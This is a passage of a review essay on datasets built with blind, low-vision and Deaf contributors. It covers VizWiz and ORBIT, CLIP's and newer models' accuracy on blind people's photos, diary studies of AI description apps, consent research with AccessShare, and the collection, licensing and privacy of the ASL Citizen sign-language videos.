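A separate test by Gurari and colleagues gives better evidence that models learned to judge the photos. In it, models ranked questions by how likely they were to be unanswerable. An existing method for spotting irrelevant questions had an average precision of 30.6%. A model trained on VizWiz reached 64% using the photo alone and 71.7% using both the photo and the question.

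These before-and-after comparisons are the kind of evidence needed to show that data fix a failure, but the models tested could only choose from a fixed list of answers. Current models can write any answer, so the same training would probably help them less.

### Where CLIP fails

CLIP is a widely used model that converts images and phrases into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar lists. It can name an object it has had no examples of by comparing the photo's list with the list for each possible label and picking the closest. Developers also use CLIP as a component of other systems, which can inherit its weaknesses.

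In their 2023 study, Massiceti and colleagues tested 25 versions of CLIP on two collections of photos taken by blind people, ORBIT and a labelled subset of VizWiz, and on two collections of web photos. Accuracy was on average 15.0 percentage points lower for the blind people's photos than for the web photos. The gap ranged from 6.7 points for the best version to 22.8 for the worst. The collections differ in what they show and in photo quality, so the researchers then examined these causes separately.

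In one test, CLIP had to choose the right label from 20 for everyday objects and for objects that assist blind people, such as guide canes and Braille displays. When the object was alone on a clear surface, CLIP was right 41.8% of the time for the disability objects and 58.9% for the everyday ones. In cluttered scenes, the figures fell to 25.8% and 50.9%. Braille note-takers, talking-book players and liquid-level indicators were among the objects it identified least accurately. One likely reason is that web captions rarely mention disability objects. One training set had only 70,939 mentions of them in 2.3 billion captions.

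They then estimated how much each photographic flaw reduced accuracy, holding the others constant:

| Flaw | ORBIT, clear surfaces | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|
| Bad lighting | 23 points | 8 points |
| Blur | 11 points | 1 point |
| Unusual angle | 9 points | 8 points |
| Object partly hidden | 9 points | 14 points |

Bad framing reduced models' accuracy on VizWiz but appeared to improve it on ORBIT. This is probably because ORBIT's contributors started filming close to the object, so the badly framed images were often close-ups, which are easier to recognise. Developers who tested only on ORBIT could have thought that framing hardly matters.

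CLIP was also 7.1 points more accurate when a label gave an object's colour ("yellow mug") than when it gave its material ("plastic cup"). Blind people often describe things by touch, so an app built on CLIP might work less well for them even with a perfect photo.

Some of these problems carried over to systems that use CLIP. The researchers asked DALL-E 2, an image generator, for pictures of ten disability objects and ten everyday ones. It drew the right object in 18 of 80 attempts for the disability objects and 74 of 80 for the everyday ones. When asked for a guide cane, it drew a walking stick, and for a "Victor Reader Stream", a talking-book player, it drew books or rivers. The researchers had chosen the objects CLIP recognised best and worst, so these rates should not be read as estimates for disability objects in general.

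### Learning an object from five examples

ORBIT's benchmark follows the steps of a teachable recogniser. A model adapts to one person's videos of objects on a clear surface, then identifies the object in each frame of that person's videos of cluttered scenes. Its score is the percentage of frames it identifies correctly. In the project's early experiments, a leading model scored about 46%.

Massiceti and colleagues later used ORBIT for a related test with CLIP. They gave it five images of each object, averaged the five lists of numbers, and had it match each new photo to the nearest average. Accuracy rose sharply:

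| Objects and setting | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Disability objects, clear surface | 41.8% | 86.2% |
| Everyday objects, clear surface | 58.9% | 88.3% |
| Disability objects, cluttered scene | 25.8% | 54.5% |
| Everyday objects, cluttered scene | 50.9% | 69.1% |

On clear surfaces, five examples almost eliminated the gap between the two kinds of object. In cluttered scenes, which are closer to how people would use an app, a gap of 14.6 points remained, and giving CLIP 40 examples did not close it.

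The researchers also had GPT-4 write descriptions of the objects, which requires no new photos. The better of two such methods cut the gap in cluttered scenes to 15.2 points, nearly as much as the examples did. But it recognised only 34.2% of disability objects, so it worked much worse than the examples despite the similar gap.

These scores can't be compared with the 46% to measure progress. CLIP had to choose among 20 objects, more than most ORBIT contributors filmed, but the wrong options came from different categories and probably often from other people's homes. A model can sometimes rule out an object because the room looks wrong. A real teachable recogniser has to tell apart objects that all belong to one person and share the same rooms.

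The experiment supports the idea behind ORBIT, that a few of a user's own images can make up for what web data lack. The method still depends heavily on web data, however, since the remaining gap was nine to ten times larger for versions of CLIP trained on fewer than 100 million images than for those trained on more than a billion.

### Newer models and flawed photos

CLIP matches photos to labels, whereas the models in today's assistants write descriptions. Automatic scoring works poorly for descriptions because it mostly measures how similar the wording is to the right answer, so a caption that says Diet Coke instead of Coke Zero can still score well. Garg and colleagues therefore graded all 7,436 captions in their test by hand, counting a caption as correct only if it gave the product, the brand and the variety.

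Their photos came from VizWiz, with 729 clean ones and 1,130 flawed ones:

| Photos | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flaws | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| One flaw | 82.8% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 48.3% |
| Several flaws | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

Blur was the most damaging single flaw for GPT-4.1, which identified 78.3% of products in photos that were only blurred, 83.6% in those that were only badly framed and 89.1% in those that were only rotated. Curved labels, as on tins and bottles, made little difference by themselves. More than half of the flawed photos had several flaws, and GPT-4.1 identified 57.3% of products in photos that were both blurred and rotated.

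The two open models, Llama and Molmo, lost far more accuracy on difficult photos than the commercial ones. People can run open models on their own equipment without sending photos to a company, but anyone who chose one for this privacy would have given up a lot of accuracy on those photos.

These scores are probably higher than users would get in practice. The researchers left out photos they could not identify, as well as photos of clothing, books, printed papers and several products together. They also took the photos from the part of VizWiz meant for training, so some of the models may have seen them before. But all four models are more than a year old, and newer ones may well handle blur better. A large gap on photos that people can read is still convincing evidence of a failure, and only real photos from blind people could have revealed it in this form.

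Garg and colleagues also surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in March 2025. About 45% said they mostly or almost always relied on AI alone to read medication labels, and more than half rarely or never checked product descriptions with a sighted person. One respondent's app had identified tinned pears as peaches, to which her husband is severely allergic. The tins feel the same, so such an error is hard to catch.

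### Assistants in daily use

A photo benchmark tests one attempt at each task, but a person can ask again or take another picture. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 20 blind and low-vision people used an app built on OpenAI's GPT-4o for two weeks. The researchers collected 551 diary entries and rated the accuracy of the app's initial descriptions at an average of 2.9 out of 3, compared with 1.96 in the group's previous study, which used an older captioning model. Average satisfaction was also higher, at 4.13 out of 5 compared with 2.76. Different photos and participants could explain some of the change, but probably not all of such a large rise in accuracy.

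The app did worse on follow-up questions, answering 22.2% wrongly and declining another 10.8%. When people asked about text or graphics, 34.6% of the replies contained something false, including a medicine dose of 200 mg instead of 100 mg. The app also handled private details inconsistently, refusing to read names and addresses on letters for some people but reading out salary information for others. Participants still rated its trustworthiness 3.76 out of 5. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues recruited only experienced users of such apps, and beginners might be even less likely to notice a wrong dose.

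Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues at the University of Maryland studied the Be My AI assistant in *Say It My Way* (2026). Eleven blind people tried it in the lab and then used it for ten days in their daily lives. They had 418 interactions with it, 363 of them outside the lab. Of the interactions outside the lab, 286 were short and successful, 53 were short or medium-length and unsuccessful, and 24 were long with mixed results.

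Users reported these outcomes themselves, and they could not always tell whether the app was right. One participant knew it was wrong when it gave February 2024 as the expiry date on a bag of salad. Others accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing-machine dials because they had no easy way to check them. The true success rate is therefore probably lower than the reported one.

The most consistent complaint was about the length of answers. In daily use, people typically wrote 10 words per interaction and got 160 back. Be My AI did not let them send a question with their first photo, so they had to listen to a general description before asking what they wanted to know. More than half of the participants considered this a serious limitation. *AI can describe a picture, but it still struggles* (Mirchandani, 2026), an October news report on a University of Maryland study of Be My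 AI, also highlighted long answers that lacked the specific information users needed.

A photo dataset would not have revealed this problem, because a description can be accurate and still waste the user's time. Fixing it may not require more photos either, because developers could change the app to let users ask a question with the first picture.

Conversation helped with some problems with photos. When the needed information was missing or unreadable, taking more photos solved the problem in 66% of cases. But the app gave little guidance on how to aim the camera. One woman photographed a razor box three times, never captured the side with the instructions, and gave up.

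Other research points to errors that better photos would not prevent. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), based on interviews with 14 Be My AI users, describes cases where the AI invented details, misread social situations and failed to work out what users wanted. Hildebrandt's *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (2026) reports research showing that models often answer without indicating that they are guessing. For someone who cannot see the photo, a warning that the answer is a guess may be more useful than a small rise in average accuracy.

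### Ninety objects for walking safely

Helping someone walk outdoors demands more of a model than reading a tin's label, because a missed obstacle can injure them. For *Identifying Crucial Objects in Blind and Low-Vision Individuals' Navigation* (Islam, Kabir and colleagues, 2024), two researchers watched videos of blind and low-vision people walking and noted everything that affected their route, gave them useful feedback or could cause an accident. They discussed their list of about 80 objects with two blind people, two people with low vision and two sighted people experienced in non-visual navigation. The final list has 90 objects, including tactile paving, kerbs, train platforms and street vendors.

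The team then checked eight datasets that developers commonly use to train vision models. It singled out nine objects as the most important, including overhanging branches, barrier posts and hoses left across the pavement, many of which a white cane is likely to miss. Only three of the nine appeared as labels in any of the datasets.

This shows a gap in the labels, but not necessarily in what current models can recognise. A detector with a fixed list of categories cannot report a hose if "hose" is not on the list, but a general model trained on web captions may have learned about hoses anyway. Islam, Kabir and colleagues (2026) address this in the longer version of the work, *A Dataset for Crucial Object Recognition in Blind and Low-Vision Individuals' Navigation*, by testing seven models of various kinds. The models often gave wrong answers or changed their answers from one frame to the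 next. The researchers did not retrain a model on their data, so the work does not yet show whether doing so would fix these problems.

The focus group also explained why recognising more objects would not automatically make a better app. Participants did not want to hear about cars on the road, small pieces of litter or anything within reach of their cane. If the app announced all 90 objects, users could miss a warning about a branch.

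The videos themselves are less clearly disability-first, because they came from YouTube and Vimeo and the people in them had not set out to contribute to a dataset. Islam and colleagues contacted the uploaders to credit them and ask permission, but an uploader is not always the person on camera. One video, for instance, is about a blind commuter in Russia, and another involves first-grade pupils. The researchers count 21 videos, but two of these are second halves of others, so there are 19 separate recordings.

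### Whether large general models have replaced the data

The big improvement in descriptions between the two diary studies came from switching to a large general model. OpenAI does not disclose enough about its training data for outsiders to tell whether blind people's photos from disability-first datasets contributed. VizWiz has been free to download since 2018, so its photos may have contributed, but the improvement could equally have come from web images and a better model.

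The clearest example of such a dataset leading to a working product is ORBIT, which led to Find My Things, an app that learns to recognise a user's own belongings. Even this case lacks a measurement of how much the ORBIT videos help people find their things. A developer could measure this by training the same recogniser with and without the videos and giving both versions to users.

Large models have probably reduced the need to collect thousands more ordinary photos for training. GPT-4.1 identified nearly every product in blind people's clean pictures without the special training that the 2018 models needed. More training data is easier to justify where general models still have few examples to learn from, such as badly blurred labels, Braille devices and one particular person's keys. CLIP's results suggest that a few well-chosen examples can help a lot with these, although they helped much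 less with cluttered scenes.

The need for test data has not shrunk in the same way. As models improve, their remaining errors become rarer and more believable, so finding them takes careful tests on real photos. The old photos are also becoming less suitable for this. Many VizWiz pictures were taken more than ten years ago on phones with worse cameras, and because they are public, it is hard to be sure that a model has not trained on them. Each photo is also paired with a single question, whereas people now hold conversations with an assistant.

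Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues have published Ask&Prompt, a dataset of the newer kind. It contains 408 of their participants' interactions with Be My AI, including the photos, the conversation and what the person was trying to do. Before the release, a researcher told each participant about any identifying details found in an interaction and asked whether to share it in full, with parts removed, or not at all. Participants withheld ten interactions, and the team redacted 43 images or pieces of text. The dataset is far too small to train a large model, but it is large enough to check whether an assistant gives people the information they asked for.

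## AccessShare: contributors inspect and decide

A blind person can't visually check a photo before agreeing to publish it, and has to rely on memory, a sighted person or software that may be wrong. The VizWiz and ORBIT teams both asked for consent in advance and left the checking to sighted reviewers. A contributor could therefore agree to publish a photo of a mug without learning that a letter was visible behind it.

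In 2022, researchers at the University of Maryland tried a different order. Thirteen blind people took photos at home, discussed the benefits and risks of publishing them, and could then decide whether to share them. Ten of them also inspected their photos with AccessShare, a web page that described the pictures automatically. Kamikubo and colleagues published the interviews in 2023, and *AccessShare* reported the inspections and decisions in 2024.

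### Taking photos with something at stake

Each participant wore smartglasses with a camera and set up a laptop for a Zoom call with a researcher. To train a teachable object recogniser, they photographed six objects many times and spoke a name for each. The team supplied three of the objects, including bags of snacks that feel the same but look different, and participants chose the rest. Participants took an average of 222 photos each and earned $15 an hour. The team wanted to publish the photos, and participants knew from the consent form that they would have to decide whether to allow this.

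Earlier researchers had mostly asked disabled people about imaginary datasets, and the answers can be unreliable because nothing is at stake and people may never have thought about the matter. In *Designing an Online Infrastructure for Collecting AI Data From People With Disabilities*, Park, Bragg and colleagues (2021) asked 30 people how much they should earn for four kinds of data. On average, about a third named a price in an interview, compared with 70% in an online survey after trying the tasks, although a written form may also make it easier to enter a number.

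However, the Maryland interviews were only partly about a real decision. Participants had mostly photographed everyday products, so they could only guess what they would decide about publishing pictures of medicine or their workplace.

### What people hoped for and feared

Before hearing any suggestions, ten of the 13 contributors named a benefit of publishing their photos, and six of these mentioned better object recognition. When the interviewer asked about risks, again without suggestions, only four named one. Three named later uses of the photos, such as advertisers working out that someone was blind, and the fourth worried about revealing where she had taken hers.

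The interviewer then described specific dangers, and most people remained calm:

- Ten had little or no concern about re-identification.
- Twelve did not mind friends, family or employers finding out that their data was in an AI dataset. A lawyer did not want potential employers to know.
- Eleven were not overly worried about software that could tell from a photo that a blind person had taken it.

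Contributors cared more about what a picture showed. Their median comfort with letting anyone download photos of food or appliances was 6 on a seven-point scale, where 7 meant very comfortable. For medication it was 3, and limiting access to approved users raised it only to 4. The median for photos taken at home was 6 if nobody else was there and 4 if relatives were. Volunteers are therefore likely to hold back some kinds of photos, including those of medicine labels, which are among the things blind people most need software to read.

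Nine of the 13 wanted to restrict the data to particular purposes, such as research or object recognition. One pointed out the cost of a research-only rule, which is that developers would have to start a new collection once they had a product ready to sell. Participants also trusted some organisations much more than others, as did the people in Park's study:

| Organisation | Park and colleagues (average) | Kamikubo and colleagues (median) |
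|---|---|---|
| Disability non-profit | 6.28 | 6 |
| Disability-focused university | 6.24 | 6 |
| Public university | 5.62 | 6 |
| Private university | 5.62 | 5 |
| Large technology company | 5.59 | 4 |
| Small start-up | 4.86 | 3 |

Participants rated large companies about as highly as universities in Park's study but lower in the Maryland one. Kamikubo and colleagues suggest that the difference reflects who was asking, because Park's team worked at Microsoft Research. One Maryland participant said they would trust a team they had done a study with, but not strangers who obtained the data from it. If this explanation is right, high ratings for universities partly reflect trust in the interviewer, and open release passes the data to people who have not earned that trust.

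Participants also disliked attaching personal details to their photos. The median rating for publishing a name or contact details was 1, however strictly the steward controlled access. Some objected to giving their race or gender, partly because they feared discrimination and partly because they couldn't see how it would help a program recognise objects. The second objection is reasonable, but without such details nobody can check whether a dataset represents blind people fairly. In Park's study, average comfort was above 6 for age, gender and ethnicity, perhaps partly because Park's team had first explained why AI needs data from a wide range of people.

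Three Maryland participants wanted to learn more about how others would use their data. Seven of Park's 30 participants wanted to follow the progress of the AI, and five were interested in trying it early. Ordinary consent forms do not provide for these requests. Sending contributors an occasional email would take little effort, but a steward who lets anyone download the data will not know about most of its uses.

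### Why photos of objects are a special case

Park and colleagues recruited people with physical, visual, hearing or cognitive disabilities through a hospital in Atlanta. Of the 30, 24 were open to contributing if it would help them or their communities, and 14 would do it unpaid. They then practised uploading six kinds of data, knowing that nobody would use it to train AI. Their answers varied with how much the data revealed:

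| Data | Average comfort out of 7 | Median suggested payment |
|---|---|---|
| Photo of a household object | 6.52 | $8.75 |
| Photo of oneself | 5.30 | $20 |
| Video of oneself speaking or signing | 5.60 | $40 |
| Video of oneself moving | 5.13 | $50 |

A few people asked more than $1,000 for a single photo or video of themselves, which Park and colleagues suspect was a way of refusing. Nobody asked that much for a photo of an object.

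Three of the six people with cognitive disabilities were more worried about privacy. Dyslexia and ADHD are often not visible, so people who have them can usually choose whom to tell, and contributing to a disability dataset could take that choice away. Most of the blind participants in Maryland had less of this choice to lose, so their relaxed attitude to photos of snack packets is weak evidence of how people with less visible disabilities would feel about recordings of themselves.

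Money was an added incentive for 19 of the 30, but some warned that it could push people who needed it into sharing more than they wanted. This is a reason not to pay much more for revealing pictures, since the extra money would be for giving up privacy rather than for work, but it is not a reason to avoid paying a fair hourly rate for filming.

### How AccessShare described a photo

After the interview, participants received an email asking whether the team could publish their photos. It included a private link to AccessShare, which worked as follows:

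1. A menu separated the photos that had trained the recogniser from those that had tested it, and then sorted them by object name.
2. For each object, a summary counted the photos with a particular feature, for example four with a face in them.
3. Below the summary were the photos, each with a short description that a screen reader could read aloud.

The descriptions came from a fixed list. The software reported whether a photo showed one object, more than one or none, whether it was blurred, and whether the object was cropped or too small. The only privacy labels were for a face and a hand, which might have a recognisable tattoo or ring, so the software could not flag a letter, a computer screen or a name on a shirt. The page also filed test photos under the name the recogniser had predicted, so some could be under the wrong heading.

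AccessShare helped people look through their photos but gave them no buttons for choosing which to share, so to share only some, they had to tell a researcher which ones to leave out. Participants suggested adding ways to filter the photos by description, approve or reject each one, and search for text. Building on one participant's comments, the researchers propose letting people delete a photo from the public dataset while leaving it in the private study data.

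### What ten people decided

Ten of the 13 joined a further Zoom session of about an hour, in which they tried the page with a researcher and discussed how to improve it. The other three never replied to the email about sharing. Those who joined made these final decisions:

| Decision | People | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 4 | Wanted to help research, or knew of nothing worrying in the photos |
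| Share some photos | 3 | Left out photos with faces, or photos they considered poor |
| Share nothing | 3 | Objected to unclear reuse, unreliable descriptions or private things in the background |

Before the session, eight of the ten had been inclined to share. Four of those eight ended up sharing less than everything. The two who had leaned towards refusing did not change their minds. This is the best evidence in either paper that people who say in an interview that they are willing to share may agree to less once they know what is in their photos.

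Two researchers separately checked the photos for personally identifiable information and found some in all ten people's sets. Every photo in one woman's set showed family pictures on the wall. She had been inclined to share but withdrew everything when she found out. Two women had deliberately kept people and private things out of view, and they had the fewest problems. Even so, 4% of one's photos showed a letter with the sender's and recipient's details, and 4% of the other's showed a relative's face.

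The collection method raised the rate, because the laptop running the Zoom call was often in view and many photos therefore contained the researchers' faces. The rate would probably be lower in a dataset collected without a video call, but photos would still capture pictures on the wall.

### Sharing after learning what was there

Some people were not put off by what they learned. One man spent at least an hour going through his photos with a sighted relative and decided that they were fine, though about half showed pictures with recognisable faces. After discussing this with the researcher, he still agreed to publish them all. Another man learned that his reflection appeared in 59% of his photos. He had those removed because he thought they were poor photos, not to protect his privacy.

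These people's choices do not show that they misunderstood the risk. A man who does not mind strangers seeing his reflection is the best person to make that decision about his own face. The pictures in the first man's home are harder to justify because, as in the ORBIT-India living room, they show other people. His relative's involvement helps only if the relative could speak for everyone shown.

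In a third case, a participant heard that faces were visible in his photos and said he was still inclined to release everything. Later in the session, he realised he could share some photos and hold back others. "I didn't know this was possible," he said, and he asked the team to leave out every photo with a face. If the researchers had recorded only his first answer, they would have concluded that he did not mind. A form that offers only yes or no can make people look less concerned about privacy than they are.

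### When the descriptions were vague or wrong

One participant refused outright, saying the automatic descriptions did not contain enough information to review the photos reliably or make an informed decision. The distrust was justified, because the face detector had missed a small picture of the participant's face on the laptop screen in most of the photos where it appeared.

Other participants were confused by "more than one object detected" because the page did not say what the extra objects were. When only one object was detected, they could not tell whether it was the one they had meant to photograph. Most relied on the summaries and opened few or no individual photos, which saved time but meant they would probably not notice if a face was missing from the count.

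Participants disagreed about how to balance accuracy against speed. Two would rather wait for people to write accurate descriptions, three preferred a quick answer while they still remembered taking the pictures, and four wanted a compromise. One also disliked the idea of strangers looking at the photos to describe them. Some participants found it hard to think of a friend they trusted to help, and one said that needing sighted help would defeat the purpose of the page.

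The quality labels made six of the ten participants reluctant to share photos described as blurred or cropped, because they thought such photos would get in the way of the research. The researchers had taken the labels from a tool that teaches people to take better training photos, and participants read them as criticism. But developers need these photos, as the tests on flawed product pictures show, and the dataset would lose much of its value if contributors removed them. A future version could leave out the quality labels, or at least explain that blurred photos are welcome.

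Better descriptions are now available. Several people Sharma and colleagues interviewed already check their photos with AI before posting them. One man used Be My AI to make sure his flat number was not visible, and a mother asked whether her child was in a picture. A current model could probably have described the family pictures and the letter that AccessShare had no labels for. But checking a private photo this way usually means sending it to a company, and the models still make mistakes. *AccessShare* also points out that the approach is circular, because blind people would be relying on AI to inspect photos that developers need because AI does badly on them.

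### Consent as a conversation

Only two people answered the consent email. The other eight gave their decision aloud during the session, and several said that talking to the researcher had helped, because they could ask about unclear pictures and learn what the team intended. One participant still wanted a written form explaining the purpose of the dataset and the protections for contributors. That person refused to share because there was too little information about how others would reuse the photos, a concern that more accurate descriptions of the pictures would not have resolved.

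A conversation also gives researchers a chance to persuade contributors. The researchers want the data, and some participants already knew the lab from earlier studies. The pressure does not seem to have worked in the researchers' favour here, since everyone who changed their mind became more cautious. Another team might be less scrupulous, so it would help if the person explaining the options had no stake in the dataset.

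The researchers say that their full procedure would take too long for a large project. That is true of an app like VizWiz, where spending an hour with each of its 11,045 users would take more than a year without a break. The procedure seems practical for small commissioned datasets. An hour with each of ORBIT-India's 12 contributors would have added only 12 hours to the 300 spent on checking and labelling. Zamiri Zeraati, who had worked on AccessShare, and her colleagues later used a shorter version for Ask&Prompt and lost very little data by asking contributors.

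### Who should judge the risk

Park and colleagues warn that people may not foresee how their data could hurt them, for example through job discrimination or higher prices for services. The Maryland interviews somewhat support this concern. Few participants thought of a risk unprompted, and some struggled to imagine one even after hearing a detailed scenario. A few who worked in IT or security were more negative about sharing, perhaps because they knew more about the risks.

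Contributors may also accept such risks out of resignation. One participant said that people had become numb to them or had given up. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025), an interview study that is not about disability, describes "reluctant" contributors, who would withdraw their data from AI training if they had enough information and a real choice. A steward should therefore not take a lack of complaints as approval.

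However, people who find a risk hard to imagine may be right that it is small. A photo of a snack packet on a bare table reveals very little. Participants who changed their minds generally did so because they had learned what was in their pictures or that they could leave some out, so they needed facts and options more than expertise in privacy.

Stewards are not always better judges either. When the two Maryland researchers first labelled the photos, they agreed no more often than chance would predict on which blurred or cluttered ones might show something private. A stranger also cannot know which details a contributor would want to keep from a particular neighbour or relative.

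People who have seen a harm happen can describe it precisely, including harms that a reviewer looking for names and addresses would not think of. In *Terms of Care*, Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026) worked with three organisations representing people with vision impairments or dwarfism. Each was preparing 400 photos of its community to improve how AI depicts disabled people, and each wrote its own conditions for using them. A Kenyan organisation opposed putting the images on social media, especially those of children, because others had turned pictures of disabled people into memes. An organisation for people with dwarfism, which had long refused requests to help market treatments, banned all pharmaceutical use. It also banned use in entertainment such as wrestling and circus acts.

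A weakness of group decisions is that one project leader made the choices for each organisation. A member who would welcome medical research on dwarfism could not permit it through that dataset. One leader worried about leading "my community astray". The leaders also doubted that anyone would enforce their conditions, and one asked if these were merely suggestions.

The fairest arrangement would probably let either the contributor or the steward block publication. No steward should overrule a contributor's refusal, however harmless the photo looks. A steward should be able to hold back a photo that its owner is happy to publish, provided the steward explains why, because nobody can recall a photo from an open dataset. This is less paternalistic than it sounds, since the owner can still post the photo elsewhere.

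## ASL Citizen: video where the face must stay visible

Contributors to AccessShare could withhold every photo that showed a face and still share the rest, but signers do not have this option. In American Sign Language (ASL) and other sign languages, eyebrow and mouth movements, gaze and head position carry grammar, so blurring the face removes part of what the person said. For this reason, ASL Citizen, Microsoft Research's collection of videos of single signs, leaves faces visible, as does *How2Sign* (2020), an earlier dataset of about 80 hours of signing. Gloves that track the hands would keep the face out of the data, but Bragg, Caselli and colleagues (2021) point out in *The FATE Landscape of Sign Language AI Datasets* that gloves also miss the face, arms and body, and get in the way of signing.

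Deaf communities are small and their members often know one another, so a viewer may recognise a contributor without any name or address to go on. (Many writers use "Deaf" for a cultural identity and "deaf" for hearing level.)

### Copying signs at home

*ASL Citizen* (Desai, Berger and colleagues, 2023) aims to help people look up signs. Sign languages have no standard written form, so someone who sees an unfamiliar sign can't type it into a dictionary. The researchers wanted a dictionary where the user performs the sign to a webcam and gets a list of the closest matches.

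The team built a website modelled on the pilot in *Exploring Collection of Sign Language Videos through Crowdsourcing* (Bragg, Glasser and colleagues, 2022). For each of 2,731 signs, contributors watched a video by a paid "seed signer" and then recorded their own version at home, which they could replay, re-record or delete. The site hid the English translation unless they asked for it, so that they would concentrate on the sign. It labelled each recording with the sign the contributor had been shown. This avoided the need to identify signs from the videos, which even linguists struggle to do consistently.

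Deaf researchers worked on every part of the project and dealt directly with contributors. The team presented the recruitment and consent materials in ASL first. It recruited through email lists and the Deaf researchers' networks, and gave each contributor a $30 gift card for every 300 videos, up to $300.

ASL Citizen contains 83,399 videos from 52 people, 49 of them Deaf and three hard of hearing. About four-fifths of the videos came from 22 people who recorded nearly the whole vocabulary.

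Before release, the team checked the backgrounds for other people, certificates and religious symbols. It blurred the whole background in 593 videos and a small patch in another 2,933, all from one person. Blurring could protect a relative who walked past, but contributors remained recognisable.

### What the videos did for recognition

Desai and colleagues tested their models only on people whose videos they had not used in training. The better model ranked the right sign first 63.1% of the time and in its top ten 90.9% of the time. The second figure matters more for a dictionary, because users can look through a short list.

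The researchers compared ASL Citizen with WLASL, a dataset that another team compiled from online videos without the signers' consent. A model trained on WLASL scored 32.5% on WLASL's own test. On ASL Citizen videos of 1,075 signs in both datasets, the WLASL model scored 8.5%, while a model trained on ASL Citizen scored 74.2%.

The second comparison exaggerates the difference because the ASL Citizen model was tested on videos made the same way as its training videos. The people in both sets copied the same seed signer and used the same website. Size also mattered, since accuracy fell to 16.2% when the team used a quarter of the training videos. But accuracy was still 48.1% with half of them, about 20,000, and WLASL has about 21,000 videos in total, so size alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. Clean labels and realistic home recordings probably helped too, and both came from working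 with Deaf contributors.

The dataset is meant to support a dictionary, which is especially useful to learners, but nearly all the contributors were fluent. Desai and colleagues expect their models to do worst with beginners, who may misremember a sign. They also warn against using the dataset alone for translation, which has to handle whole sentences and facial grammar.

Accuracy varied between signers as well. *Studying and Mitigating Biases in Sign Language Understanding Models* (Atwell, Bragg and Alikhani, 2024) found that the better model was right 67.8% of the time for men and 59.1% for women, although most people in the training set were women. The test included only six women and five men, so a few unusual signers could account for much of the gap. The researchers narrowed the gap and raised overall accuracy by training a model more often on poor-quality videos.

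### Videos taken without asking

Many other sign language datasets come from television or the web. RWTH-PHOENIX-Weather, a standard test for recognising continuous signing, consists of interpreted German weather forecasts. The interpreters agreed to appear on television, which is different from agreeing to have the footage used to train software. *YouTube-ASL* (2023) uses publicly posted videos.

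| Dataset | Signers | Amount of video | Basis for using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL Citizen | 52 | 83,399 single signs | Signers' consent |
| WLASL | 119 | 21,083 single signs | None from the signers |
| PHOENIX-Weather (version with separate test signer) | 9 | About 7 hours | Public broadcast |
| *YouTube-ASL* | More than 2,500 | About 1,000 hours | Public posting |

Another weakness of broadcasts is that the people on screen are rarely deaf. Bragg and colleagues' 2021 analysis cites a study in which interpreters got 26% to 58% of utterances wrong during three minutes of live work. Interpreted signing also has unnatural pauses and sentence structures, so software trained on it may learn signing that deaf people don't use among themselves.

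YouTube is harder to dismiss as a source because it has many more signers than any project has recruited, and they sign whole sentences on subjects they choose. ASL Citizen shows that researchers can ask permission and still get better results for single signs, but not that they could collect a thousand hours of conversation this way.

Other teams have worked with Deaf media. For *Towards Privacy-Aware Sign Language Translation at Scale* (2024), researchers licensed more than 70 hours of video from the host of The Daily Moth, an ASL news programme. A Deaf media non-profit helped organise the collection of *FSboard* (2024), a Google-funded dataset of words spelled out by hand, which signers recorded on smartphones.

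### What ASL Citizen's contributors agreed to

The consent form published by Microsoft Research gives the company a "perpetual, worldwide, royalty-free, irrevocable license" to use contributors' image and likeness for the project and "any related services", and the company may pass those rights on. It may also use the results in commercial products, and does not plan to pay contributors if it does. Contributors could delete videos or withdraw only until the public release.

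The form disclosed all this but was much less complete about the risks. It listed only two: discomfort at contributing videos of oneself and the chance of seeing someone else's offensive video. It did not mention being recognised or having a video misused. Yet Bragg, Koller and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Collection of Sign Language Datasets*, had already found that signers' most common worry was misuse, such as having their videos turned into memes or fake profiles. Bragg was also the lead investigator on ASL Citizen, so the team had good reason to list misuse as a risk.

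On the form, contributors were also told not to discuss the project outside the study team, except for what was already public. This is an odd condition for a community project because it could discourage people from asking Deaf friends whether the terms were fair.

Microsoft Research's licence gives outsiders narrower rights than Microsoft has. They may use the videos only for non-commercial research that is consistent with the signers' consent. They may not pass the videos on or contact anyone in them, and must destroy the personal data when the research ends. These terms are much stricter than ORBIT's open licence. However, Microsoft Research's *ASL Citizen* project page offers a direct download with no application, which makes it hard to know who has the videos or whether they have deleted them.

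YouTube-ASL relied on public posting, but it handles withdrawal better than ASL Citizen in one way. It was released only as a list of video IDs, so if an uploader deletes a video, later users of the dataset can't get it. Deleting a video does not erase earlier downloads, and the uploader may not be the signer. But it lets some people withdraw after release, which ASL Citizen does not.

According to the datasheet on Microsoft Research's *ASL Citizen* site, the team withheld individual demographics to protect privacy. Atwell and colleagues later published them so that others could study bias, and Microsoft's *ASL Citizen* (2024) download page now includes the file. The consent form had allowed for this, and without such details nobody could have measured the gap between men and women. But adding an age and a home state to a video of someone's face makes that person easier to identify. The 2024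 analysis grouped people by decade of age and by four regions of the country, so a file with only those categories would have served the same purpose.

### Disguising a signer

If software could hide who is signing without damaging the language, many of these problems would shrink. Bragg and colleagues' 2020 study was an early test of the idea. They asked 61 ASL users, 34 of them deaf or hard of hearing, to sign "hello" to a webcam and watch themselves on screen. The picture was first unaltered, then flattened into shades of grey, and finally showed a cartoon tiger's head in place of the signer's. The site recorded nothing, but asked whether people would have let others use each version to develop ASL software:

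| Version | Company's Deaf advocacy group | University's Deaf Studies group | Public website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 90% | 89% | 36% |
| Grey shading | 87% | 87% | 56% |
| Tiger face | 64% | 64% | 46% |

Grey shading raised the number of people willing to share on the public website from 22 to 34. It had no such effect for the company or university, where nearly everyone was already willing. The tiger made people less willing to share privately, apparently because they thought it would spoil the data. One participant explained that "the face is used for contextualization of the sign". Deaf and hard-of-hearing participants most liked the idea of a cartoon character that reproduced their expressions, but the researchers did not have one to test.

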